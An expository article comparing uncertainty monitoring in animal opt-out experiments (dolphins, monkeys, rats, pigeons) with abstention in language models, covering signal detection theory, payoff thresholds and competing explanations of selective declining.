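# Uncertainty monitoring in animals and abstention in AI systems

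## What it is to decline a question because one is uncertain

Uncertainty monitoring is the capacity to keep track of how likely one is to be wrong and to act on it. Psychologists look for it in animals with an opt-out task, in which the animal can either answer a question, usually about something it sees, hears or remembers, or decline it. J. David Smith and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1995 with a bottlenosed dolphin, and others have since tested monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons. Separately, engineers since the 1950s have built classifiers that can also decline uncertain cases. Developers now train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots, on whether they respond "I don't know" to questions they can't answer correctly.

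An animal declines a question by making an *opt-out response*. Many animal researchers call this an "uncertainty response", which implies one explanation of the behavior. An AI system *abstains* when it gives no answer or passes the question to someone else. A *forced trial* offers no way to decline and gives the baseline for accuracy. Animals and machines that decline mostly the questions they would have got wrong do better than those that answer everything. Researchers dispute what produces this selective declining, and in particular whether the subject has to represent its own state of mind.

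### One monkey, one language model

*Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes a task in which a monkey uses a joystick to move a cursor on a screen. The screen shows a box of lit pixels, a letter S and a star. The monkey should move the cursor to the box if it holds exactly 2,950 pixels (dense) and to the S if it holds fewer (sparse). Moving to the star ends the trial and brings up a new one that the monkey is certain to win. In such tasks, a correct answer usually earns a reward and a wrong one a time-out, a dull wait before the next trial. The experimenters kept adjusting the difficulty so that many boxes were near the limit of what the monkey could tell apart. The two monkeys whose results Smith shows used the star most at the densities where they did no better than chance at telling dense boxes from sparse ones.

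In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trial of much the same form. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offered four names. The model had to reply with a single number, 1 to 4 for a name or 5 to abstain. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that some questions might have no correct option, though every question did, and advised them to choose 5 when no answer was clearly right. The researchers had already put the same 1,000 questions to the same models in forced trials, without the option to abstain. Those trials gave them a measure of confidence, an estimate of the probability that the chosen answer was correct, and the fifth option could not have affected it.

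The monkey sees a picture and the language model receives a string of text, and each picks one response from a short list that includes declining. The monkey gains or loses something on nearly every trial and can learn from it. The model is not rewarded or penalized during the test, so any caution it shows comes from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

### A noisy signal and a criterion

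Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical description of decisions like the monkey's. The same box does not make the same impression every time, because eyes, attention and memory all add noise. The theory treats each impression of density as a point on a line, with distances measured in standard deviations of the noise. If sparse boxes of one difficult kind produce impressions that scatter around 0 in a bell curve, and dense boxes produce impressions that scatter around 1, the two curves overlap heavily. An impression of 0.8 comes more often from a dense box, but a sparse box produces it fairly often too.

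The monkey therefore needs a cut-off, the *criterion*. With the criterion at 0.5, it calls everything above 0.5 dense and everything below sparse. It will then correctly call 69% of dense boxes dense (the hit rate) and wrongly call 31% of sparse boxes dense (the false-alarm rate). If it moves the criterion up to 1, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 16%. The monkey has become more reluctant to say "dense", but its eyesight has not changed.

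The measure of the eyesight is *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"): the distance between the centers of the two curves divided by their standard deviation. Here it is 1. Nobody can observe the impressions directly, so researchers work it out from behavior:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the criterion at 0.5 this gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and for the criterion at 1 it gives 0 − (−1) = 1. The criterion moved and d′ stayed put, which is the reason for having two separate quantities.

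An opt-out response adds a second criterion. The monkey answers "sparse" below the lower criterion and "dense" above the upper one, and declines in between. Smith fitted this model to the responses of a monkey named Baker in a memory task, where the line represents the strength of a memory trace rather than an impression of density. He simulated 226,981 artificial subjects with different placements of the two criteria, ran each through 8,000 virtual trials, and selected the one whose responses were closest to Baker's. Its response rates were, on average, within about 3 percentage points of Baker's.

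An impression's position on the line also indicates how likely the animal is to be right. If dense and sparse boxes are equally common and d′ is 1, an impression of 0.5 makes either answer equally likely to be correct, while an impression of 1.6 makes "dense" correct three times in four. Distance from the midpoint can therefore serve as confidence, whether or not the animal mentally represents probabilities.

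### From scores to answer probabilities

Researchers can often read off the internal variable of a classifier or language model. For each possible output (each category, or each word or word fragment that could come next), the network computes a score called a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

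Suppose a model assigns logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 to the four options of a question. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 12.76, so the probabilities are 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. The model chooses the first option, and its probability, 0.58, is one possible measure of the model's confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this implicit confidence. Explicit confidence is what the model writes in its response, such as "I'm 70% sure".

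The 0.58 is the probability that the network produces a certain symbol, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right. For example, a network can put 0.95 on answers that are right 70% of the time. Researchers correct for this using questions with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. They chose the constant that made confidence match accuracy most closely on a separate set of 1,000 questions. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would lower the top probability from 0.58 to 0.41 without changing the order of the options.

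When answers are free text, a second question can be used to estimate a model's confidence. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, showed a model its own candidate answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". They then converted that difference into a probability using an S-shaped curve fitted on 500 question-and-answer pairs.

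A system must also turn its confidence into a choice to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the chance of abstaining as a smooth function of the confidence measured on the forced trials, adjusting for each question's difficulty. The model's implicit threshold, the counterpart of the monkey's criterion, is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. A separate quantity, which they call the policy temperature, describes how sharply behavior changes around that threshold.

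### When declining pays

How cautious should the subject be? Let a correct answer earn 1, an error cost c, and declining earn r. If the probability of being correct is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

and answering beats declining when this is greater than r. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > r + c, and so the payoff rule is to answer only when

p > (r + c) / (1 + c).

Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, an error loses c points and declining gains r points. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining when the probability of being correct is above (c + r)/(1 + c), a result known in machine learning as Chow's rule. If an error loses as much as a correct answer gains and declining gains nothing (c = 1, r = 0), this threshold is 0.5. Adding a small reward for declining (r = 0.2) raises it to 0.6. If an error loses three times what a correct answer gains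 and declining gains nothing (c = 3, r = 0), the threshold is 0.75. A test that counts only correct answers has c = 0 and r = 0, so the threshold is zero and a guess is always worth making.

All these versions are in use. In the classic animal task, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, declining earns a small sure reward, so r is above zero. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes monkey experiments in which declining brings neither reward nor punishment, so r = 0 if one ignores the time saved. For language models, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tests a scheme in which a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. At t = 0.75, this calls for the same choices as scoring a correct answer 1, an error −3 and an abstention 0, though it looks more generous, because subtracting 0.75 from every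 score and dividing by 0.25 turns the first set of scores into the second. Terven and colleagues use another scale, with 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining, which makes the threshold τ.

The rule also determines where the monkey should set its two criteria. If d′ = 1 again, with c = 3 and r = 0, the monkey should answer only when its impression is below −0.6 or above 1.6, where it has at least a 75% chance of being right. It would then decline about 67% of trials and get 83% of the rest correct, compared with 69% on forced trials. Its average score would rise from −0.23 to 0.11 per trial. With c = 1 and r = 0, it should never decline, because the better of two answers is always at least 50% likely to be right. To see opting out in a two-choice task, an experimenter has to penalize errors heavily or reward declining.

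Real animals complicate this because they lose seconds instead of points in a time-out, and nobody knows exactly how much a monkey dislikes waiting. Smith therefore scored strategies in rewards per minute. He simulated 5,151 placements of the opt-out region under the timing and penalties of the memory task. The placement that best matched Baker's behavior was close to the one that earned the most rewards per minute.

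Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows p, its chance of success. Moon distinguishes three conditions for following a stated threshold: abstaining has to be an available reply, the threshold has to apply to the probability of being correct, and the model has to have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. A model can abstain often without meeting most of these conditions, so frequent abstention does not by itself show that it declines because it is uncertain. The open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that Moon tested abstained far more once the prompt named "I abstain" as a permitted reply, but hardly changed their behavior when the stated threshold rose.

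### Three families of explanation

Suppose a subject declines on the right trials and at about the right rate. There are three kinds of explanation for how it does this.

An *associative explanation* uses only learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, think such explanations account poorly for several important results, but they describe how one would work for a dolphin trained to tell a tone of 2,100 Hz from lower ones. Tones so close to 2,100 Hz that the dolphin could barely hear the difference had mostly led to time-outs, so answering when it heard them may have become slightly aversive, while the opt-out response led to something better. The dolphin could have learned to escape those tones as it might learn to escape anything unpleasant. Rewarding the opt-out response directly makes this even easier, because the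 response itself then becomes attractive. Formal models in Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*, confirm this danger. *Metacognition in animals* makes the same kind of criticism, asking whether the usual evidence rules out an explanation based on "familiar learning principles".

A *first-order explanation* can credit the animal with beliefs, desires, feelings and estimates of risk, as long as they are all about the world. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) suggest that a monkey facing a hard discrimination imagines what each response will lead to. It expects that either answer will probably lead to a time-out, so opting out feels more attractive, and it opts out. The monkey may believe only weakly that the box is dense, and that weakness affects what it does, but a weak belief about a box is not a belief about a belief.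 Carruthers and Williams contrast the thought that the left-hand line is longer, which is first-order, with the thought that one is uncertain whether it is longer, which is higher-order.

This account differs from the associative accounts, although both deny that the animal is thinking about its own mind. Smith and his co-workers had presented the choice as one between associative control by stimulus cues and metacognitive control by uncertainty cues. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2004) called this a false dichotomy and offered a third alternative, "genuinely cognitive, neither associative nor stimulus driven, but purely first-order in character". Carruthers and Williams likewise accept that monkeys make flexible decisions under executive control and say that their objection doesn't rest on association. An experiment that rules out every associative account may therefore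 provide no evidence against theirs.

In a *metarepresentational explanation*, the subject represents its own mental state as a mental state. It declines because it registers that it does not know or remember. Metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognition, is a broader term, and authors disagree about whether it requires metarepresentation. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* claims that animals have "functional features of or parallels to" human metacognition, which leaves the question open. Carruthers and Williams argue for a stricter use of the term. In their view, a process can control another without being about it. Attention, for example, regulates perception but is not called metacognitive. They consider weaker readings, on which an animal might monitor its thinking without concepts, or think about a thought without recognizing it as one, just as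 a walker can wonder about a dark shape without recognizing that it is a bear. But they argue that even then the animal must represent its own cognitive process somehow.

The same division applies to language models, though less neatly. A model might abstain because its training paired similar-looking questions with refusals. It might instead respond to how strongly the candidate answers compete, or form a separate assessment of its own answer. Steyvers and Peters write that human confidence is usually thought to rest on this kind of separate assessment, a second-order representation, and that language models may not form one unless prompted to.

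### Why the payoff rule cannot choose between them

The payoff rule links a probability to a choice but doesn't specify how an animal arrives at that choice. With c = 3 and r = 0, as before, an animal could follow the rule by remembering only the average result of each response to each sort of box. For boxes it classifies correctly 60% of the time, answering has brought it 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 per trial. For boxes it gets right 90% of the time, answering has brought 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Declining has always brought 0. If the animal chooses the response with the higher average result, it declines the 60% boxes and answers the 90% ones, as the rule prescribes, without estimating any probability. An animal that weighs the risk of a time-out makes the same choices, as does one that thinks "I'm not sure about this".

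Smith himself insists that signal detection theory can't show whether declining is automatic or conscious, because the model with two criteria fits both. He writes that a toaster makes optimal toast and a French chef makes optimal food by completely different means. Kumaran and colleagues similarly say that their account of confidence and threshold describes what a model computes, not how the network carries it out.

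Smith thinks the density task counts against simple stimulus control. Near the threshold, dense and sparse boxes can produce the same impression, so the monkey can't use the impression to choose an answer, and he infers that a slower, controlled process must decide. This inference seems too quick. An impression that is useless for choosing between "dense" and "sparse" may still be a very good predictor that answering will go badly, and that is all an associative learner needs to decline. In their 2009 paper, Smith and colleagues answer a related argument by saying that if every internal state counts as a stimulus, then even a person reporting doubts about a philosophical proof is under stimulus control, and the term excludes nothing. That is fair, but it shows only that the associative account needs limits on what counts as a stimulus.

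An experimenter has to change something other than the payoffs to separate the families. An animal that relies on stored rewards should struggle when stimuli are unlike any it has been rewarded for, or when feedback no longer follows the response that earned it. An animal that judges risk or monitors its own mind could still decline sensibly in these cases. The first-order and metarepresentational accounts are harder to distinguish, because a weak belief about the box and a correct thought about that weak belief will nearly always lead to the same response.

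## The opt-out experiments with dolphins, monkeys, rats and pigeons

The first animal to take an opt-out test was Natua, the bottlenosed dolphin in the 1995 experiment. On each trial he heard a tone and pressed one of three paddles. The left paddle ("High") was correct for a tone of 2,100 Hz, which came up on half the trials, and the right paddle ("Low") was correct for any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A correct choice earned food. The middle paddle ended the trial and replaced it with a low tone so easy that Natua always got it right. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, stress that the middle paddle earned no food itself, though it led to a near-certain reward one step later.

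The experimenters varied the pitch of the low tones to find the point where Natua could no longer tell them from the high one. His answers switched from mostly Low to mostly High at about 2,080 Hz. He chose the middle paddle most often near 2,085 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone below the high tone, and seldom chose it for tones he could easily classify.

People who took a version of the same test declined sparingly, mostly near their own thresholds, and said they had declined when they did not know the answer. Natua's pattern of responses was nearly identical to theirs. This similarity can't show that he had thoughts like theirs, because the two-criterion model fits both automatic and conscious declining.

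On some trials, Natua also swam slowly towards the paddles, waggled his head or worked his jaw. The researchers asked observers who did not know the pitch of the tones to rate these behaviors, and then used factor analysis, which finds common dimensions behind many ratings. They found one strong factor, which they interpreted as hesitation and wavering. It rose and fell with pitch in the same way as his use of the middle paddle.

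Smith and colleagues think this counts against the idea that declining was just a third habit attached to a third kind of sound, since a dolphin with such a habit would have no reason to dither. They also doubt that any auditory system could hold a separate category for sounds so close to 2,100 Hz, especially when the tones came a minute apart and a noisy exchange with the trainer took place in between, so there was probably no "middle tone" for Natua to learn about. That seems right, but two response tendencies of nearly equal strength could also make an animal dither without any monitoring. Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020) describe another problem that the dithering creates in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, which is that an animal may learn to decline whenever it finds itself hesitating. It would then be reacting to its own behavior, which is a cue like any other, and would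 not need to represent its state of mind.

### Monkeys and the density task

In *The uncertain response in humans and animals* (1997), Smith, Shields and colleagues extended the method to people and rhesus monkeys with the density task, in which choosing the star led to a sure win. Like the dolphin, the monkeys declined trials mostly near the boundary between the two categories.

In a companion experiment that year, Shields, Smith and David Washburn made the star less attractive. Monkeys compared two boxes of pixels and judged whether their densities were the same or different. Choosing the star cancelled the trial but did not guarantee a win, and the next trial came only after a time-out, which grew longer if the monkey overused the star. Difficulty depended on the difference between the two boxes, so a box of a given density could appear in an easy trial or a hard one. A monkey therefore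 could not learn to avoid particular densities, though it could still learn to avoid small differences.

In all these tasks, the animal declines in response to the same sound or picture that makes the trial difficult, so a learned association alone could explain its choice.

### Two criteria

By the 2000s researchers had settled on two behavioral criteria for crediting an animal with metacognition. *Metacognition in animals* states that the animal should decline more often when the discrimination is difficult, and that it should be more accurate when it chooses to answer than when it cannot decline. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, calls the second effect accuracy divergence because the gap in accuracy should widen as the task gets harder.

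The second criterion is easy to meet in a weak form. Suppose an animal takes 50 easy tests, on which it is right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. If it has to take all of them, it gets 75% correct. If it can decline tests and turns down 30 of the hard ones at random, it answers 50 easy tests (45 correct) and 20 hard ones (12 correct), or 57 out of 70, which is 81%. Its accuracy goes up by 6 points just because it avoids hard tests, even though it has no idea which of them it would have failed.

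The comparison is more informative within a single level of difficulty. The animal in this example gets 60% of hard tests right whether or not it can decline them. An animal that declines the particular hard tests it would have failed gets more than 60% of the rest right. To do this, it needs a signal that varies between trials of the same difficulty, such as how strongly it remembers the picture on each trial. The strong form of the criterion therefore rules out declining by difficulty level alone, but it doesn't show what kind of signal the animal uses instead.

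### Hampton's memory test

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001), monkeys chose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. A monkey saw a clip-art picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, touched one of two icons to take or decline the test. If it took the test, it had to pick the original picture out of four, so a guess would succeed one time in four. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong choice earned nothing, while declining earned a guaranteed but less desirable reward. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

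The monkeys' accuracy on forced tests fell as the delay grew, and they declined tests more often after long delays. When they could decline but chose to take the test, they remained accurate even after long delays. The results therefore met both criteria, the second in its strong form, because the monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced tests after delays of the same length.

In another experiment, Hampton occasionally left out the picture at the start, so the monkey had nothing to remember. Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, reports that from the first session the monkeys declined these trials more often than normal ones. They had had little chance by then to learn what such trials led to.

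Crystal describes Hampton's design as the field's gold standard, in part because of how carefully it dealt with simple explanations. Here is what a monkey could have been responding to when it touched the "decline" icon:

- *The test pictures.* The monkey had not seen them yet, so it could not have learned to avoid difficult sets of pictures or to escape from pictures that looked alike.
- *Competition between answers.* In the density task, an animal may pick the star simply because neither of the other responses is strong enough to beat it. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, explain that a choice made before the test avoids this, because there are no answers on the screen to compete with the option of declining.
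- *The length of the delay.* Eaton and colleagues raise this possibility: declining paid better after long delays, so the monkeys might have used the passage of time as a cue. But this would not make chosen tests more accurate than forced tests after the same delay, and the monkeys declined more trials without a picture even when the delay was equal.
- *The missing picture.* A trial that starts with no picture is visibly unusual, and an animal might avoid it for that reason. This makes the no-picture trials weaker evidence than they first appear, though it does nothing to explain the results on normal trials.

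The remaining candidate is the memory itself, or whatever makes it strong on some trials and weak on others. A choice made after the stimulus has gone is harder to explain by stimulus cues, because the icons look the same on every trial with a choice, so the difference that guides the monkey has to come from something it has carried through the delay. Smith and colleagues conclude that Hampton's monkeys "knew they did not know". I think this goes further than the experiment does. A monkey could use a weak memory trace as a signal to decline without representing it as a weak memory, just as it could use a faint impression of density. Hampton improves on the density task by showing that the signal is internal and concerns memory, but a monkey can still learn to decline in response to an internal signal. Crystal argues that a simple model of competing response strengths, with a memory trace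 that decays over time, predicts Hampton's results, including those from trials with no picture.

The basic finding extends to other kinds of memory. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) tested monkeys on the order in which things had happened, with the difficulty set so that they were right on 60 to 80% of tests. The monkeys had to take a third of the tests. On the others, they could touch a thumbs-down icon to decline, and then earn one food pellet by touching a red bar several times. They declined harder tests more often, and were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced ones. However, the monkeys were experienced, and before the experiment each had to decline the hardest trials in a perceptual task 30 percentage points more often than the easiest. The study shows that monkeys with this skill can use it on memories of order, but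 it is weaker evidence of how common the skill is among untrained monkeys.

### The rats

In *Metacognition in the Rat* (2007), Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's design for eight rats. A rat first heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. The four durations up to 3.62 seconds counted as short, and the four from 4.42 seconds upward counted as long. The rat then poked its nose into one of two lit openings, either to take a test or to decline it. If it took the test, two levers appeared, one for "short" and one for "long". The correct lever gave six food pellets and the wrong one gave none, while declining gave three. On a third of the trials, only the test opening was available.

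The published results met both criteria. Rats declined the test more often when the noise's length was close to the boundary between short and long. As the tests got harder, their accuracy fell more steeply on tests they were forced to take than on tests they chose. According to the paper's abstract, rats "know when they do not know the answer".

But these results come from three of the eight rats. The other five took almost every test they were offered (97.8% on average), and Foote and Crystal judged that they had failed to learn what the openings did. A critical essay on LessWrong, also titled *Metacognition in the Rat*, offers a better explanation, which is that these payoffs never give a rat a good reason to decline. Declining earns half as much as a correct answer and an error carries no penalty (r = 0.5, c = 0), so the payoff rule puts the threshold at 0.5, and a rat that guesses blindly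 between two levers has a 50% chance of being right. A rat that took every test therefore earned as many pellets as possible on average, so the five rats may have learned the task after all.

The other three rats sometimes declined when answering would have earned them more food. By the essay's estimate from the paper's graphs, one of them declined about 40% of the easiest tests, although it got over 95% of them right when forced to answer. Answering such a test earned about 5.7 pellets on average, and declining earned 3.

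The accuracy gap between chosen and forced tests also seems too large for selective declining to explain. According to the essay, even a rat that rarely declined the hardest tests got about 75% of them right when it had a choice, and slightly under 50% when forced. The essay estimates that the rat that declined least often of the three declined 15% of the hardest tests. If this rat got 75% of the remaining 85% right, it took and passed about 64% of all its hardest tests. It should then have scored about 64% on forced tests even if it would have failed every test it declined. If the readings from the graphs are roughly right, either the lack of an option to decline disrupted the rat's performance on forced tests or there were too few tests for a reliable comparison.

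The essay proposes that the rats had learned to sort the noises into three categories, pressing one lever for short noises, pressing the other for long ones, and declining the test for medium ones. On a forced test with a medium noise, the rat would have to guess. This explains the general pattern and reveals a weakness in adapting the design from monkeys to rats. Although the noise is over when the rat chooses, the same eight durations recur throughout the experiment and the two possible answers never change, so the rat can classify the noise as soon as it ends and remember "medium" until the choice. Hampton's monkeys had no comparable middle category of picture. The three-category account doesn't fully explain the forced scores either. If the rat that declined 15% of the hardest tests guessed on those and got 75% right on the rest, it would score 71%, which is even further from the reported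 figure.

Foote and Crystal tried again with a different method, in which eight rats could sometimes choose to hear a noise a second time before the test. They reasoned that rats would choose to repeat a noise when they were in a poor state to judge it, for instance because they had not been paying attention. When rats had to repeat a noise, they would sometimes be in a good state to judge it, so they should do better on difficult noises than when they chose to repeat. The rats showed this pattern, and Foote concluded in her 2010 thesis that the data documented metacognition in rats. But when she and Crystal published the experiment two years later, they wrote that other parts of the data did not fit and that the results "call into question previous findings suggesting that rats have metacognitive abilities".

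Later work with rats partly supports both sides. Yuki and Okanoya (2017) found that rats, like Hampton's monkeys, declined memory tests when the experimenters had left out the item to remember, but only when the test offered six possible answers, not two. This fits the payoff rule, since a blind guess succeeds half the time with two answers and one time in six with six. It also suggests that poorly chosen payoffs could hide an ability the animals have. Studies of whether rats look for missing information also conflict. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023) reports that rats looked back for a cue far more in a task that required it. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, Iwasaki and Taniuchi (2023) found that the four rats they tested did not explore more when they would need the information later.

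### Pigeons

Pigeons were among the first animals given a memory test they could decline. In 1999, Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth suggested that their pigeons might show signs of metacognition, but Sutton and Shettleworth cast doubt on this in 2008. Reviewers now generally count the pigeon results as null. Pigeons do not meet the two standard criteria that monkeys meet.

This matters because pigeons are very good at learning links between stimuli, responses and rewards. Smith and colleagues argue that if such learning were enough to produce adaptive declining, every species with a basic capacity for it should succeed, and results would differ much less between species than they do. The argument is reasonable but not decisive. Any associative account has to include a reason why some good learners fail, but the species took different tests, with different rewards and penalties and different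 amounts of training. An associative learner will only learn to decline if the signals it can detect predict its errors well enough and declining is rewarding enough. Crystal adds that a failure is not evidence that an ability is absent, since new methods have overturned long-held conclusions about what a species can do. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have done better in some versions of these tests than in others.

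### Which species pass which test

According to Subias and colleagues, researchers now largely agree that great apes and certain macaques have some ability to monitor and control their own thinking, but the question remains open for capuchins. Their review covers only primates, while Eaton and colleagues survey a wider range of animals. The table combines both accounts with the dolphin and rat studies. Its middle columns separate declining a test from looking for missing information, for example by peering into a tube that might contain food.

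| Animal | Declining difficult tests | Looking for missing information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenosed dolphin | Yes, with tones (one animal) | No result | Smith and colleagues |
| Rhesus macaque | Yes, in perceptual and memory tests | Yes | Subias and colleagues; Eaton and colleagues |
| Great apes | Yes, in orangutans given memory tests | Yes, in chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas | Subias and colleagues; Eaton and colleagues |
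| Capuchin monkey | Yes in some memory tests; rarely or never in density tests | Repeated failures | Eaton and colleagues |
| Rat | Three of eight animals in the 2007 study | Conflicting results | *Metacognition in the Rat*; Iwasaki and Taniuchi |
| Pigeon | No, in memory tests | No result | Eaton and colleagues |
| Western scrub jay | No result | Yes | Eaton and colleagues |
| Dog | No result | Inconsistent | Eaton and colleagues |
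| Arctic fox | No result | No (one animal) | Eaton and colleagues |

A "yes" is based on many experiments with different tasks for rhesus macaques, but on a single animal for dolphins. The negative results vary just as much. The fox was a former pet aged about 13, so we can't conclude much about foxes in general from his failure to look into a box. In an early experiment, ten dogs rarely checked where the food was before choosing. A later experiment used more dogs and a task much closer to what a dog would do anyway, which was to look through a gap in a fence. These dogs looked more often when they had not seen where the experimenters put the food.

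For this reason Subias and colleagues recommend giving the same species several kinds of test, each open to different alternative explanations. They note that opt-out tasks need intensive training, which gives animals time to learn cues, and that animals might use different strategies in different tasks. In a more natural version used with apes, an experimenter hides food under one of several cups, and the ape can either try to find it or accept a less attractive but guaranteed reward.

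The review also reports agreement that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the performance of nonhuman primates. Crystal had already written in 2019 that asserting a consensus would not resolve the controversy. He wants proponents to specify a model of metacognition in enough detail to compare its predictions with those of simpler models. He had been optimistic about the rat results until 2008, when Smith and colleagues published a model without metacognition that met both standard criteria.

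## Models that reproduce opt-out behavior from learned rewards

Smith, Michael Beran, Justin Couchman and Mariana Coutinho believed that some animals do monitor their uncertainty, but their 2008 model showed that a simulated animal with only learned response tendencies could also pass both standard criteria. It declined the hard trials and did better on trials it chose than on forced ones.

### Three competing responses

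In *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote explain how the model works. Each impression of a stimulus gives every available response a certain strength, and the animal makes the strongest response. In the density task, "sparse" is strongest for the sparsest boxes, which the animal almost never gets wrong, and its strength falls exponentially towards the middle of the scale. The strength of "dense" falls in the same way from the densest boxes towards the middle. The opt-out response has the same modest strength across the scale, because declining always has the same result.

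Suppose density runs from 0 to 60. Each main response has a strength of 1 at its own end of the scale and halves every 10 steps, while the opt-out response stays at 0.2. When the animal's impression is 20, "sparse" is the strongest response at 0.25, so the animal chooses it. At 30, "sparse" and "dense" are both at 0.125, so the animal declines. It declines whenever its impression is between about 23 and 37.

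For this animal, declining is no more attractive in the middle of the scale than anywhere else, but the two competing responses are weaker there. The animal therefore declines in the middle without having learned to avoid it. Crystal and Foote call this a stimulus-independent account, to distinguish it from the older idea that an animal learns to decline particular stimuli.

### Why chosen trials go better

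The second criterion is no harder to meet. Suppose an animal has three equally frequent percepts, and has learned that answering succeeds 95% of the time after the first, 80% after the second and 55% after the third. A correct answer is worth 1, an error 0, and declining 0.6. The animal does whatever has paid best, so it declines only after the third percept. Its accuracy on chosen trials is

(0.95 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.875

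and on forced trials, where it has to answer after all three percepts, it is

(0.95 + 0.80 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.767.

The animal needed only three remembered averages and a comparison with 0.6.

If each percept came from a different stimulus, the animal would meet only the weak form of the criterion, which any animal can meet by avoiding hard stimuli. But if the three percepts are three strengths of memory for a single picture, the animal still scores 0.875 when it chooses to take the test and 0.767 when it is forced to, even though the picture is equally difficult in both cases.

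The bell curves for the density task, centered on 0 and 1, give the same result. If declining is worth 0.6, an animal that has learned what answering earns at each impression will decline between about 0.1 and 0.9, where neither answer is right more than 60% of the time. If it sees the same dense box many times, its impression will be above 0.9 on 54% of trials, and it will correctly answer "dense". On 18% of trials the impression will be below 0.1, and it will wrongly answer "sparse". It will decline the other 28%. It therefore answers correctly on 75% of the trials it chooses to answer, compared with 69% when it has to answer every time. The animal has met the strong form of the criterion by using the rewards it learned from past trials.

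Crystal and Foote accept that the 2008 model explains their rat data. They think it explains Hampton's monkeys equally well, with the fading of a memory trace in place of density. When Hampton left out the picture, the most recent trace was from the previous trial and had almost faded, so the opt-out response would have been the strongest.

### The behavioral economic model

The 2008 model sets the strength of the opt-out response without explaining why it has that value. In *The Behavioral Economics of Choice and Interval Timing*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) proposed a model that derives choices from payoffs, designed for experiments on how animals time intervals. In the model, the animal stores the payoffs that each response has brought for each perceived value of the stimulus, and makes the response with the highest payoff. They applied the model to opting out in *Metacognition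 in animals*, which has the same title as Crystal and Foote's article.

Suppose response 1 is correct after stimulus S₁, response 2 is correct after stimulus S₂, and a correct response earns an amount A of food. The animal has access only to a percept, x. A stimulus of intensity I produces percepts in a bell curve centered on ln I with standard deviation σ. The logarithm means that the animal's ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on their ratio, so 2 and 4 seconds are as easy to distinguish as 4 and 8. The expected payoff of response 1 is

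Q₁(x) = P(S₁ | x) × A

where P(S₁ | x) is the probability that S₁ produced the percept. Bayes' theorem gives this probability:

P(S₁ | x) = P(S₁) × P(x | S₁) / P(x).

The payoff of response 2 has the same form. Averaged over the percepts that a stimulus of intensity I can produce, the probability of response 2 is

P₂(I) = ∫ p₂(x) P(x | I) dx

where p₂(x) is 1 for percepts at which response 2 has the highest payoff and 0 for all others. An opt-out response adds a third payoff, which is the same at every x.

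Foote and Crystal gave their rats six pellets for a correct answer and three for declining. With these rewards, this model never opts out, because even a blind guess earns as many pellets on average as declining. The modelers therefore assumed that the rats were averse to risk, since many animals prefer a fixed amount of food to a gamble with the same average. They replaced A with Aᶜ, where an exponent c below 1 means that each extra pellet adds less value than the one before. Their fitted value of c was 0.46, which makes three pellets worth 73% as much as six. The model therefore declines whenever its better answer has less than a 73% chance of being right.

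The modelers first set σ to 0.38 to match the rats' accuracy on forced tests. With this much noise, a sound of 3.62 seconds would seem longer than 4 seconds about 40% of the time. They then chose c to match how often the rats declined. The model met both criteria, but it declined the easiest tests less often than the rats did. It was also more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones at every duration, while the rats showed this advantage only on the hardest tests. Since the modelers chose c to reproduce the rats' declining, the fit is not independent evidence that the rats were averse to risk.

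Hampton's memory test was harder to model. The modelers set memory noise to σ = d₀ + kD, where D is the delay, d₀ the noise at no delay and k the rate of forgetting. In the first version, the model declined more often as the delay grew, but then less often at long delays, because the percepts became so scattered that many fell outside the region where it declined. Hampton's monkeys declined more as the delay grew. The modelers then let the model learn separate rewards for each delay. Answers bring less reward after long delays, so declining becomes the best choice for a wider range of percepts. This version met both criteria.

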